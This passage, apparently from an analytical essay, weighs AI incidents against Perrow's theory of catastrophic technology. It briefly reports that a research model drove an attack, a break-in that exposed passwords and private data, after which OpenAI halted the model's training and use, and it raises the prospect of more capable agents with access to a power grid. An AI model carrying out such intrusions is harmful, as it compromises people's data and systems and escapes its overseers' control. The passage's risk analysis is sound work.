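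Perrow's most drastic recommendation was to abandon some technologies altogether. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. The incidents do not justify abandoning AI more broadly, because the known harm was limited and they provide no estimate of what society would lose without it. But they are not much reassurance either, because Perrow judged technologies by the worst accident they could cause, and little can be inferred from a break-in that exposed passwords and private data about what more capable agents could do with access to a power grid.
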